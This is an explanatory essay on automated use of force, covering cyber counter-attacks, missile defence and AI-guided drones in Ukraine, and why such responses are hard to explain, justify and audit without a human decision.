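# Force started by machines: why responses without a human decision are hard to explain and audit

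## What it means for a machine to start a response, and what there is to explain

Machine-initiated force is a forcible act, physical or cyber, that a system starts without a person deciding on that act at the time. People built the system and somebody switched it on, perhaps months earlier and with only a general kind of threat in mind, but nobody chose to act against the particular missile, intruder or vehicle. Landmines and the guns that warships carry against incoming missiles are old examples. Newer developments include cyber attacks that can unfold faster than a person can read an alert, and the use in many recent systems of machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, the lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) argued that worries about explainability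 grow when machines start action without human involvement, and gave automated replies to cyber threats as an example.

### From blocked traffic to a strike

The mildest automated response is to refuse traffic. A firewall, the program that filters what enters a network, drops messages from a suspicious address. A stronger response is to disconnect an infected computer from its neighbours, or take the whole network offline, so that the damage cannot spread. Neither step touches anything outside the defender's own equipment, though a hospital that takes its network offline may seriously disrupt its own work. Both are minimal defensive responses, meaning the least action that stops an attack for the moment. As far as Deeks and colleagues could tell in 2018, most cyber defences went no further.

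Missile defence destroys its target, which is normally a weapon already in flight with nobody on board. The usual examples are the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome interceptors. Iron Dome finds an object by radar, then uses features such as its direction and speed to determine whether to engage it.

A counter-attack aims to damage or disable the presumed source of an attack. In the cyber case, the source is a computer, quite possibly in another country. It is only presumed to be the source because an attacker can take over machines in a third country and launch the attack from there. Deeks and colleagues note that a cyber counter-attack could also do physical harm. They point to a cyber attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant that, according to press reports, was meant to cause an explosion.

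At the far end, a system selects and strikes a person, a vehicle or a building. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, operators had sent the drone to the gas station, and software on board then chose what to hit. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and never reached its target. This account is based on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and the wreckage, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. A system that returned fire could choose its target in the same way, although this strike was not a response to an attack.

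Only some of these acts count as force in the legal sense used in the UN Charter, which restricts force between states. Deeks and colleagues point out that not every response to a cyber attack does. A state whose network closes itself off may not need to claim self-defence. It may well need to if its system counter-attacks, depending on how grave the incoming operation was and what the counter-attack does abroad. A missile or drone strike on people or property in another state is force on any ordinary reading. An interception is also forcible in the plain sense of the word, though it hits a weapon rather than another country's people or territory.

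### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify these systems by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of detecting, choosing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person authorises the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person authorises or supervises the particular action.

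Ukraine's newer interceptor drones keep a human in the loop, according to the country's defence ministry, as reported by Outlook India. The operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command to engage, and the drone then guides itself to the target. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) gives more familiar examples. A pistol does nothing until somebody pulls the trigger, so a person is in the loop. A car on cruise control holds its own speed, but the driver can take over at any moment, which puts the driver on the loop. People are out of the loop with a sentry gun that, once a commander has turned it on, fires at anything moving inside a set area.

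The commander can also turn the gun off, which arguably puts a human back on the loop. The entry treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as one of degree. It places Phalanx and Iron Dome on the "out" side, even though both may allow human control, because a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine does. That seems right, since a supervisor with two seconds to notice an error and press a button has little practical ability to intervene.

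The three phrases are not agreed legal categories either, as Outlook India notes. Official definitions tend to depend instead on whether the weapon can pick its own target. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take the US Department of Defense's wording as typical: an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so its definition does not separate "on" from "out". Its 2012 directive on such weapons also left out autonomous platforms for cyber operations, so the main American policy did not cover one of the main areas for automated responses.

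At the United Nations, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked on the same problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The 2026 version adds that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this still too broad, since a missile interceptor can kill people when debris falls on a town.

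The group's chair also had to say whose choice of target counts. According to a UN transcript, a weapon may fall outside the description if the attackers themselves chose the specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. If they only set a class of targets and the system determines which objects in it to engage, the weapon falls inside. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to fall inside, because its operators chose a place, its makers chose a class of object, and the software chose which object to attack. None of this is binding yet. In November 2026 the CCW's member states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

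### Informing a decision and taking it

Much military software analyzes satellite images or intercepted messages, estimates how likely an attack is, and leaves an official to decide whether to respond. Israel's military likewise says that its targeting tools help analysts cross-reference information and that officers approve the targets. Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that a system is not autonomous as such if it uses machine learning to detect and classify a target and then presents the result to an operator, who may or may not engage. Deeks and colleagues call informing a decision "far less radical" than making it.

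The same software can inform a human decision or take the decision itself, depending on whether its output goes to a screen or to the launcher or the program that sends the disabling command. ("Takes" is shorthand. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines only execute processes and make no decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law.) A military can therefore change the software's role by changing the wiring and procedures around it, without changing the software itself.

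### Fixed rules and trained networks

How a system gets from input to output is a separate question from what role a person has in the process. A network engineer might write a fixed rule that blocks an address for ten minutes if it sends more than a thousand connection requests in a second. The program counts the requests and compares the count with a thousand. Anyone with the rule and the log can follow every step and predict what will happen at 999 requests and at 1,001. A large rule-based system may contain many thousands of such rules and take weeks to read, but a patient person can read it.

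A neural network works by a long chain of arithmetic. The input, such as the pixels of an image or measurements of network traffic, enters as a row of numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. After many layers it produces a single score, for instance 0.93 for "attack", and the system acts if the score exceeds a threshold. An automatic procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights. During training, it adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples with known right answers.

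A trained model can be very accurate even when its makers understand little about how it reaches its outputs. A large network holds millions of weights or more, and no single weight represents "too many requests" or "propane tank". An engineer can repeat the arithmetic line by line, but the lines do not correspond to reasons. Deeks and colleagues give a military example in which the creators know roughly what data went in but may be unable to determine how much the output depended on troop movements, informants' reports, social media chatter, or some factor that nobody had anticipated. In some simpler trained models, each input has one visible weight. Puscas calls these "white box" models and adds that they are far less powerful than the "black box" kind, which is why militaries do not use them everywhere.

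The computer in the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing which classes of object to attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. This is valuable evidence of what the drone's makers wanted it to hit, but the list of classes is not enough to explain why a network classifies a particular patch of an image, on a particular approach, as one of those objects.

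Autonomy and opacity are different properties. A landmine acts with no human in the loop, but its trigger is easy to understand. A neural network that advises a general is opaque even though a person makes the decision. This difference is easy to miss because some writers, including Puscas, use "automated" for predictable systems and "autonomous" for less predictable ones, while Lundgren and Wood cite the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for the view that no clear technical distinction separates the two. Responses are hardest to explain when an opaque system acts before anyone has decided.

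### What people want when they ask for an explanation

"Explainability" covers at least three demands. Before using the system, a commander wants to predict how it will respond to a given kind of threat. While it runs, an operator wants to understand what it is reacting to, in time to stop it if it is wrong. After the system acts, someone wants an account of why it did so.

Puscas uses a separate word for each. She links "interpretability" to having enough data to predict an outcome, uses "transparency" for a display that gives real-time understanding, and reserves "explainability" for looking back at what the machine did. But she also defines explainability in the same study as the ability to describe a system's internal logic in human terms, so even a careful specialist uses the word in two senses. Diplomats draw their own distinctions. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group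 of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses a draft paragraph that lists predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as separate requirements.

A system can meet one demand and fail another. Ten thousand trials may show a commander how a network behaves under given conditions without anyone learning why. Good records may let an investigator establish what a system received and did, even if nobody could have predicted it. The operator's demand is the hardest to meet because there is so little time. Suppose the screen shows an 87 per cent probability that an object is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether 87 is enough, and what the other 13 per cent means. A display that lists the information behind the estimate would help more, and Deeks and colleagues think this should in principle be possible for threat assessments. But it would also give a busy person more to read in combat.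 If the whole response is over in milliseconds, no display can help, which leaves only prediction beforehand and the account afterwards.

Different people want different things from that later account. A military investigator needs sensor readings, software versions and settings. Deeks and colleagues name a more political audience, made up of the UN Security Council, allies, other states, publics at home and abroad, and in rare cases the International Court of Justice. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a foreign minister. Lundgren and Wood draw on research that describes explanations as "inherently contextual", meaning that they depend on the audience and the task.

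Some of these people are asking for a justification. An explanation is a true account of why a system produced its output; a justification gives reasons that show the act was lawful or right, whatever caused it. Suppose a defence system disables a server abroad. The explanation might be that the server's traffic resembled attacks in the training examples, which pushed the score over the threshold. That could be true and the act still wrong, because the server belonged to a clinic whose computers an attacker had hijacked, and blocking the traffic would have been enough. Or the government might justify the act by proving that the server was running a grave attack which nothing milder could have stopped, without knowing which features of the traffic had triggered the system. The engineer who has to repair the system needs the explanation, while the state whose server was disabled will want the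 justification.

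## The case that force without a human decision cannot be properly explained

Governments seldom fully explain why they used force, usually because they want to protect their informants, their intercepts and the methods behind them. Deeks and colleagues argue that machine learning could create a worse problem, because a state that relies on an opaque system, such as a large neural network, may be unable to give its reasons even if it wants to.

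A state that keeps its reasons for using force secret still knows what they are. Its ministers can debate them in private, an inspector with the right clearance can check them, and the government can disclose more if silence becomes too damaging. The paper cites Israel's strike on the al Kibar facility in Syria as a case where openness about the information behind a decision helped persuade other states that the force was legitimate. A state that never had reasons for using force cannot disclose them to its own ministers or anyone else.

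Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is unable to explain a machine's use of force or unwilling to, so a government that would rather not explain itself may be tempted to blame the machine's complexity. Deeks and colleagues expect some states to try this. They reject the excuse because a state is responsible for the systems it deploys, as it is for its officials.

### What the person contributes

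This much applies to any opaque system, including one that only advises, but advice goes to a person. If a machine estimates a 90 per cent chance of attack and shows that the estimate rests on troop movements and stockpiled weapons, leaders can add what they know, for instance that the other government announced an exercise last month. They can also notice what the analysis has left out.

Deeks and colleagues write that the concerns are "heightened" when machines start action without human involvement. They reason that if nobody understands how a neural network reaches its conclusions, predicting how a defensive system will respond to an attack is difficult and perhaps impossible, since the network may produce new solutions to new situations. A person can reject a strange recommendation from a network that only advises, but a network that controls the response acts on its output without that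 check.

Another reason, mostly implicit in the paper, bears more directly on explanation. When an official has decided to use force, others can ask her what she believed, what she doubted, what else she knew and why she thought nothing milder would work. Her reasons may be poor, but she can give reasons specific to that case.

An automated system has to settle the same matters without a human. In the cyber case, according to the paper, programmers must get the system to determine whether an incoming operation is an armed attack, meaning a use of force grave enough to entitle a state to defend itself by force, or something less. The system must then start a matching response and keep it within legal limits. If a neural network does all this, the record may hold little more than a score and a threshold, and nobody formed any belief about the particular attack before the response began. The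 computation is the only reason for acting at that moment against that target. That reason is thin because machine learning works by correlation. A high score means that the traffic resembles past attacks, but it doesn't establish who sent the traffic or what they wanted.

Deeks and colleagues predict that other states and the public will not accept the explanation "We went to war because the computer told us to." They cite no survey or historical case, but the prediction is easy to believe. A government whose power station has just exploded will want to know whether the damage was deliberate and whether it will happen again, and it would learn neither from that explanation. It could not easily find out for itself either. Deeks and colleagues point out that even if the government obtains the attacking software, the code may be too opaque for it to tell an accident from a deliberate act, and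 that a hostile state could hide its intent there.

Deeks has since raised a related worry in a policy brief for a research project on automated decisions to use force. The project's findings appear in Erskine (2025), *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. Deeks writes that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error, so states should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people. The brief gives no evidence that adversaries would react this way. If Deeks is right, a state that can only say its system malfunctioned is in a weaker position than one that can say an officer misread the screen.

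Deeks and colleagues fear that opaque systems could also weaken domestic checks on going to war, both from parliaments with a constitutional role in the decision and from members of the public who might oppose a conflict. They single out automatic cyber defence. A parliament cannot debate a response that is over in milliseconds. Afterwards it could examine the decision to install the system, but not a decision to strike, because nobody would have made one.

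The authors still accept some automation because cyber operations may move too fast for people, but they would confine machines to minimal defensive responses wherever possible.

### MonsterMind

The best-known example of a machine that might strike back comes from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. In an interview published by *Wired* in August 2014, he described a programme code-named MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, its software would constantly scan internet traffic for patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks, and could then strike back at a foreign attacker without any human involvement.

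It is unclear how far the programme had got. The Christian Science Monitor called it "planned" and "in the works". An Agence France-Presse report, carried as SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, said the agency was still developing it and cited a leaked document. The presenter of PBS News Hour told viewers that the government "ran" it. All three relied on the same *Wired* article, so they count as one source. The NSA declined to discuss specifics, and its spokeswoman said that Snowden should take the matter up with the Department of Justice. None of these reports establishes that MonsterMind ever went into operation or struck anyone, or what "firing back" would have involved.

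Snowden's main objection was that attackers can disguise where an attack comes from. Somebody in China could make an attack look Russian, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also objected on privacy grounds, because the agency would have to intercept all traffic, including the private messages of people in the United States, to find hostile traffic. A state that wanted to show why such a system had fired would have to reveal what it had been reading, so it might be unwilling to explain even if it could.

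A scholar's blog post from the same day, Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014), is closer to the argument about missing reasons. It objects to automatic strikes, though not to automatic blocking, because an automatic strike removes the capacity to deliberate about whether the harm is worth it. Whoever writes the counter-attack has to do so before any attack happens, and so must guess how much force they would think right in a situation they have not seen. The post also argues that if the system can already block the attack, there is no good reason to strike back without human oversight.

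That last point is hard to answer, at least where the block works. Other parts of the post go too far. It concludes that the NSA was already waging automatic cyberwar, which the reports do not support. It also states without qualification that autonomous cyber attacks cannot be proportionate. One of its grounds is that a one-size-fits-all response cannot suit every situation, but a programmer can write a rule that scales the response to the attack. (A rule that scales is still a long way from somebody stopping to ask whether the target is a hospital.)

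These reports do not state that MonsterMind used a neural network. Ordinary security software has long used fixed rules to compare traffic with the patterns of known attacks. Snowden's objection would hold even if engineers could read every line of the code. The log would then show exactly why the system had struck the hospital, but the hospital would still be offline. MonsterMind is therefore good evidence for the worry about removing the person from the decision, but much weaker evidence for the worry about opacity.

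### Provoked replies and runaway exchanges

The attacker in Snowden's example disguises itself to avoid blame, but Deeks and colleagues describe one that wants to provoke a response. This attacker knows that a rival's defences strike back automatically, so it launches its attack from computers it has taken over in a third country's critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. The rival's system strikes back at the grid. The third country has now been seriously damaged by a state it never attacked, and its leaders are under pressure to respond. If they do, the attacker has started a war between two other states.

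The attacker can improve its chances by feeding the defence false signs of hostility. Deeks and colleagues mention fake communications chatter in both countries, forged video and audio, and large numbers of automated accounts that stir up public discussion. A system that assesses threats may take in all of these as data, and each could raise its estimate of the threat. Militaries have long practised this kind of deception. Deeks and colleagues think that machine learning makes it both more likely and more likely to succeed, though they cite no case in which an attacker has provoked an automated reply in this way.

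People fall for such tricks too, but they can take their time. South Korea took several weeks to attribute the sinking of one of its warships to North Korea, an example the paper uses in another context. An automatic counter-attack has to treat the question of who attacked as settled within moments.

A provoked response would also be awkward to explain afterwards. "Your power grid was attacking us" would be true but would do little to justify the damage. The state would have a better defence if it could show that somebody had set a trap. If its system were readable, investigators could identify the forged message that led it to respond. If the system were opaque, the state might suspect that forgeries had fooled it but be unable to say which of them affected its decision, or whether any did.

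The other danger can arise without a third party. Deeks and colleagues warn that if two states both rely on automated self-defence, they may find themselves in an armed conflict "without either immediately knowing it". They compare this to the stock-market crash of May 2010, which they attribute to the interaction of automatic trading systems. American share prices plunged, then recovered most of the loss in well under an hour.

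Two automated systems can escalate an exchange of force quickly. Suppose one state's system answers every hostile act with a response 1.5 times as strong, and the other's with a response 1.2 times as strong. Each programmer might regard that as modest, but every full round multiplies the force by 1.8, and after ten rounds it is about 357 times where it began. If each reply takes a twentieth of a second, the ten rounds take one second. Both rules fit on a single line, so escalation does not require opaque systems, but opacity makes it harder to foresee because neither side can work out in advance what its own system will do, let alone what the two will do together.

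If anything, the comparison with the stock market understates the problem. An exchange can halt trading, cancel the worst trades and reconstruct the sequence from its own records, but no equivalent body has authority over two hostile states. Each state could account for its own replies at most, and neither would be keen to share its logs.

The danger extends beyond computer networks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, her short introduction to the paper, Deeks (2018) borrows a fictional scene from a New York Times blog. Estonian and Russian patrols meet on a snowy border, each accompanied by an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots have opened fire on the soldiers, leaving a dozen dead or injured. A Russian soldier might have seen the man stumble. He might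 also have fired in panic, but someone could then have asked him to explain his decision.

Deeks and colleagues consider that machines might help here. An algorithm could play out possible exchanges in advance, as programs do in the board game Go, then choose the best response and warn people of the likely consequences. Programmers could also limit what it may do. But Deeks and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms sometimes behave unpredictably when they meet other algorithms. Go also has fixed rules that both players know, and cyber conflict does not. In her brief for the Erskine report, Deeks suggests that the United States and its closest intelligence partners test their systems against one another, both as allies and as mock opponents. That seems sensible, but the most important system to test is the adversary's, which the adversary will not share.

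### The missing person and the opaque machine

The argument so far has combined the absence of a person with the opacity of a machine, but one can occur without the other. The table separates them, using the example of a defence that disables a server abroad.

| | Readable system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides on the act** | The rule and the log show why the alert went off. The person can say why it warranted a strike. | Nobody can fully say why the alert went off. The person can still say what else they knew and why they acted. |
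| **No person decides on the act** | The rule and the log show why the system struck. Its designers can say why they wrote the rule, but nobody considered this case. | Nobody can fully say why the system struck. Officials can say why they deployed it and what limits they set. |

The lower left cell is a counterexample to the claim that force without a human decision can never be explained. If a fixed rule disables any server that sends a certain sequence of commands, and the log shows that this server sent it, the explanation is complete. It is probably more accurate than the account most officials could give of their own decisions. Removing the person from a readable system does not make its actions harder to explain. It does remove the chance that somebody would have noticed the hospital, which is a serious loss, but one that concerns whether the act was right.

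The absence of a human decision matters more when the system is opaque. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.93 for "attack" and an official has to decide whether to strike. She knows that the same server attacked an ally on Monday. She telephones the host country, and its authorities refuse to act. If she then authorises the strike, she can present a case for it that barely depends on the network. Without her, nobody makes the telephone call. The state might still discover afterwards that the server really was dangerous and use that to justify the strike, but nobody would have had that justification in mind when the strike took place.

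A human decision-maker and a readable system can therefore each partly make up for the lack of the other. A state with neither can give general reasons for deploying the system, but its only reason for a particular act is the system's output. Deeks and colleagues have a strong argument about this situation, though it is a narrower claim than their sentence about machines that start action without human involvement might suggest.

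Even this depends on what the person does. If the official approves every score above 0.9 without looking further, she can explain only that the computer told her to, and the upper right cell is hardly better than the one below it. Heller (2023) argues more broadly that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons compares the machine with an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. He is not replying to Deeks and colleagues, whose own paper warns about officials who defer to computers, but the comparison does need to be with the officials a state really has.

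### Who decided?

Removing the person also makes it less clear whose decision the act was. Deeks discusses this in her 2024 article *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, which she introduces in Practice Source's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. She compares automated self-defence with the authority that American presidents have delegated to subordinates. President Eisenhower delegated the power to launch nuclear weapons to seven military officials, and more recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. She notes that such arrangements can weaken civilian command, lead to acts that do not reflect the president's intentions, and obscure who made the decision in a particular case.

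A state that lets a system defend it by force may be delegating in the same way, but to a machine. One of her examples is a cyber defence that responds to attacks on military installations by triggering implants already placed in the attacker's systems, which then cause physical damage. If a general had ordered the strike, a committee could summon him and ask for his reasons. With the automated defence, the committee would have to work back to the people who approved the system, placed the implants and set the conditions for using them, and any of them could truthfully reply that they had not ordered this strike.

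In a separate post, however, Deeks suggests that autonomy may centralise key military and legal decisions by moving them from the field to headquarters, where the tools are developed. People at headquarters have time to take legal advice, argue about thresholds and write down their reasons, which a lieutenant cannot do in the middle of an attack. An auditor might prefer those records to a lieutenant's memory. But the recorded reasons would still be reasons for a policy, written before anyone knew about the server, the clinic behind it or the unanswered telephone call.

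Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, doubts that reconstructing a decision matters so much. In a 2026 blog post he argues that international law increasingly judges cyber operations by their effects and by what a state could reasonably have foreseen, so opacity need not let anyone escape responsibility. A state that released a poorly tested system would be responsible for the predictable harm even if nobody could explain why the system caused it. Deeks and colleagues agree that the state stays responsible, so they and Marques disagree less than it first seems. Marques shows that a victim may be able to assign blame without an explanation, but the victim would still have no way of knowing whether the same thing will happen again.

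### Machines that might explain more

Despite their worry, Deeks and colleagues concede that a well-designed system could make a state's reasons clearer than they are now. Its algorithms could list the factors behind an output and the weight given to each, although they caution that the amount of data and the relationships within it may be too complex for people to understand. They also expect preparation to help, because a state that takes proper care before deployment has to work out how its decisions are structured and how the algorithm weighs its inputs. They suggest that the resulting account could be more accessible than human reasoning, and preferable to an official's appeal to "experience" or "intuition".

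This is a large concession, because it makes the person seem rather opaque too. Nobody can inspect an official's reasoning directly, and the tidy reasons she gives to an inquiry may not be the ones that moved her. It is therefore not quite fair to compare an inscrutable machine with a human whose reasoning is assumed to be transparent.

However, the concession applies only to systems that people have built to be readable, which the table already showed can be explained without anyone in charge of the particular act. The paper offers much less hope for deep networks. It says that if states insist on transparency and explainability, using machine learning systems whose reasoning nobody can get at may be impossible "for now". How far that 2018 claim still holds is a technical question.

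A readable list of factors would not satisfy everyone either. Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University, who contributed another brief to the Erskine report, argues that technical transparency should not come at the expense of social and political transparency. An engineer may learn from a table of weights why a machine took a foreign server offline, but a member of parliament is more likely to ask who authorised the machine to do that and whether anyone told the public.

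## The case for responding without waiting for a person

People who defend ships, bases and networks argue that a person's judgement comes too late; they rarely claim that a machine's is better. Deeks and colleagues quote a senior Pentagon acquisitions official of the Obama years, who argued that waiting for human permission would slow American robots so much that "enemy AI without such constraints would beat us". Booker and Musman (2020) make a similar case for network defence in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, writing that cyber attacks can be far too fast for a human in the loop, and sometimes for a human on the loop. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet, adds the moral argument that when drones attack in large numbers, requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths, including civilian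 deaths.

Someone who holds this view can accept that a person would have given better reasons for the response, but argue that those reasons are of little use to a crew whose ship sinks before the person decides.

### How much time there is

A ship's radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying five metres above the sea until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the earth curves. A missile flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 93 seconds, and one flying at twice the speed of sound takes about 41 seconds. A gun like Phalanx, the ship's last defence, can hit the missile only over roughly the final two kilometres, which leaves about seven seconds against the slower missile and three against the faster one.

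If an officer takes ten seconds to check the screen and get the captain's approval, the time available to respond has already run out. The officer could switch the gun to automatic when an earlier warning arrives, but would not have time to approve the shot itself.

Waiting for approval is a bigger problem when many drones attack at once. If 40 drones reach a base within two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the operator can approve only 12 and the other 28 arrive unopposed. More operators would help, if the base has them. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy Russian drones in the air without anyone approving each interception. Ukraine's defence ministry says its newer interceptors keep a human in the loop, so either the models work differently or the two accounts conflict. The speed argument is already part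 of American policy for close defence. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons permits human-supervised systems to select and engage targets when defending bases and vehicles against large, fast attacks like the one above.

The time available to respond to a cyber attack is harder to state. Deeks and colleagues write of operations that take place "at the speed of light". Signals can travel that fast, but harm usually takes longer because an intruder normally has to enter one computer, move to others and reach something that matters. The defender has from the first alarm until the last of those steps to respond, which may be hours if the intruder is typing commands by hand.

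A program that copies itself can spread faster than people can respond. In January 2003 the Slammer worm at first doubled the number of computers it had infected roughly every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached about nine in ten of the vulnerable machines on the internet. An administrator who called a colleague before blocking the traffic would probably have been too late. Slammer used no AI, but Booker and Musman, who work at the American research organisation MITRE, expect AI to make future attacks faster and stealthier, at a scale people could not handle if they had to approve each response.

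Attacks also produce more log data than people can read in time to respond. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from a rehearsal for Locked Shields, a two-day exercise in which each defending team protects more than 140 real and simulated machines from live attackers. The dataset draws on more than six million log entries. Reading six million entries at one per second, without a break, would take a person about 69 days.

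Even a person with time to act may choose badly. Booker and Musman demonstrate this with a very small game. An attacker tries to reach two target computers, each behind one intermediate computer. The defender sees only imperfect alarms and on each turn can reset either intermediate computer, reset everything, or do nothing. In one version, the alarms give false positives 10 per cent of the time, and the attacker usually waits instead of moving. To play optimally, the defender then has to keep track of long runs of alarms that might be hiding a real intrusion. For some versions of the game, a diagram of the best strategy has more than 100,000 nodes. Booker and Musman think that a person making a hurried decision probably could not handle such subtleties. The game is a simulation with invented penalties, so it does not show that software would beat a trained team on a real network, but it does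 give a reason not to assume that a person's later decision would be better.

### Jammed links and missing operators

In Ukraine, the operator often cannot reach the drone at all. Operators fly drones by radio, receiving video and sending back commands, and a jammer drowns out both with noise. Distance can also break the link, because a drone that flies low and far enough drops below the radio horizon. Svitan, a Ukrainian expert quoted by Komersant, gives jamming and distance as reasons for putting AI on board. In the mode he describes, the software takes over when the link fails and the drone is too far out to return, so the drone can either attack something or be wasted.

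But a drone that must finish its flight alone need not choose its own target. The operator can pick a vehicle while the video still works and leave the software to steer the last stretch, which keeps a human in the loop. The Cipher Brief describes this as the usual arrangement: most systems use autonomy for final guidance, for navigating through jamming or for avoiding collisions, and few select targets independently. Jamming supports a machine's choice of target only where nobody could see the target before the link failed. The price of holding back in that case may be one lost drone, and the cheapest cost about $400. (It may also be a Russian gun that goes on firing.)

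Most of these are also attacks rather than responses. A base that defends itself can run a cable to its launchers, so the argument from jamming is weaker for the automated defences that worry Deeks and colleagues. It is stronger when the defender is a distant drone or an underwater vehicle.

Ukraine is also short of drone operators, and Russia is targeting those still serving. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, after Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, began striking well behind the front. Evacuating a wounded soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours. Front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some have only 30. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to move drone operators off the battlefield, first by having them fly from anywhere in the country and ultimately through full autonomy.

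Moving operators to a safe city protects them and still leaves a person in charge of every strike. Ukraine's ground robots held front-line positions under remote control for 45 days in late 2025. But a remote pilot still flies one drone at a time, so moving pilots away does not ease the shortage of pilots, and it gives Russia a longer link to jam. Danger, the pilot shortage and jamming together make a much better case for autonomy than any of them does alone.

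The shortage extends to the people who check targets. Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in early 2026. That is about one every 86 seconds. A single reviewer could not think seriously about each target at either rate. But twenty reviewers on duty at all times would have nearly 17 minutes for each Avengers detection, and not every detection needs a decision to strike. A military can give each reviewer more time by hiring and training more people, but that would not help in the last seven seconds of a missile's flight.

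### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

According to a report published on 10 June 2026, Ukraine used ten drones that found and attacked Russian soldiers with no person choosing the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the attack as a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, though many readers took the report as news of a current practice.

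The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to a journalist at a Ukrainian embassy event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He said of the system, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Piloted drones sent afterwards reportedly found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kyiv has not confirmed the test. It officially says it does not field systems that select and engage targets without a person, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception.

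The Chasiv Yar account comes from one man with a product to promote, describing an event two years earlier. The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 at least left wreckage for investigators to examine. These reports don't establish how many people died at Chasiv Yar, whether all of them were soldiers, or what the drones would have done if a civilian had walked past.

The accounts also disagree about how the drones lost their communications link. Homeland Security News Wire reports that they were "cut off" from it, which suggests jamming, while Small Wars Journal reports that the drones cut the link themselves. If Small Wars Journal is right, the Ukrainians chose to give up control rather than losing it to Russian jammers, and the episode is weak evidence that jamming forces militaries to let machines choose. It would still be evidence that some people in the Ukrainian defence industry were willing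 to try this.

### The British debate

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems because it considered them outdated, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. By the end of May the Financial Times was reporting that officials might drop the requirement that people choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a line from that report: "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop."

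*Βρετανία* (2026), a fuller account in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, attributes a very similar remark to Al Carns, then the armed forces minister. Carns wanted the option of removing the person from the decision when circumstances required it, because Britain's opponents would not accept the same limits. He pointed out that some British missile systems can already find and engage targets with little human intervention, and maintained that none of this conflicted with government policy.

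He may have been right about that. "Context-appropriate" does not plainly require a person to choose each target, and a minister could argue that in some contexts it is appropriate for a person only to switch the system on. The ministry also still says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Dropping the requirement might therefore change what officers feel free to do more than it changes the written rule.

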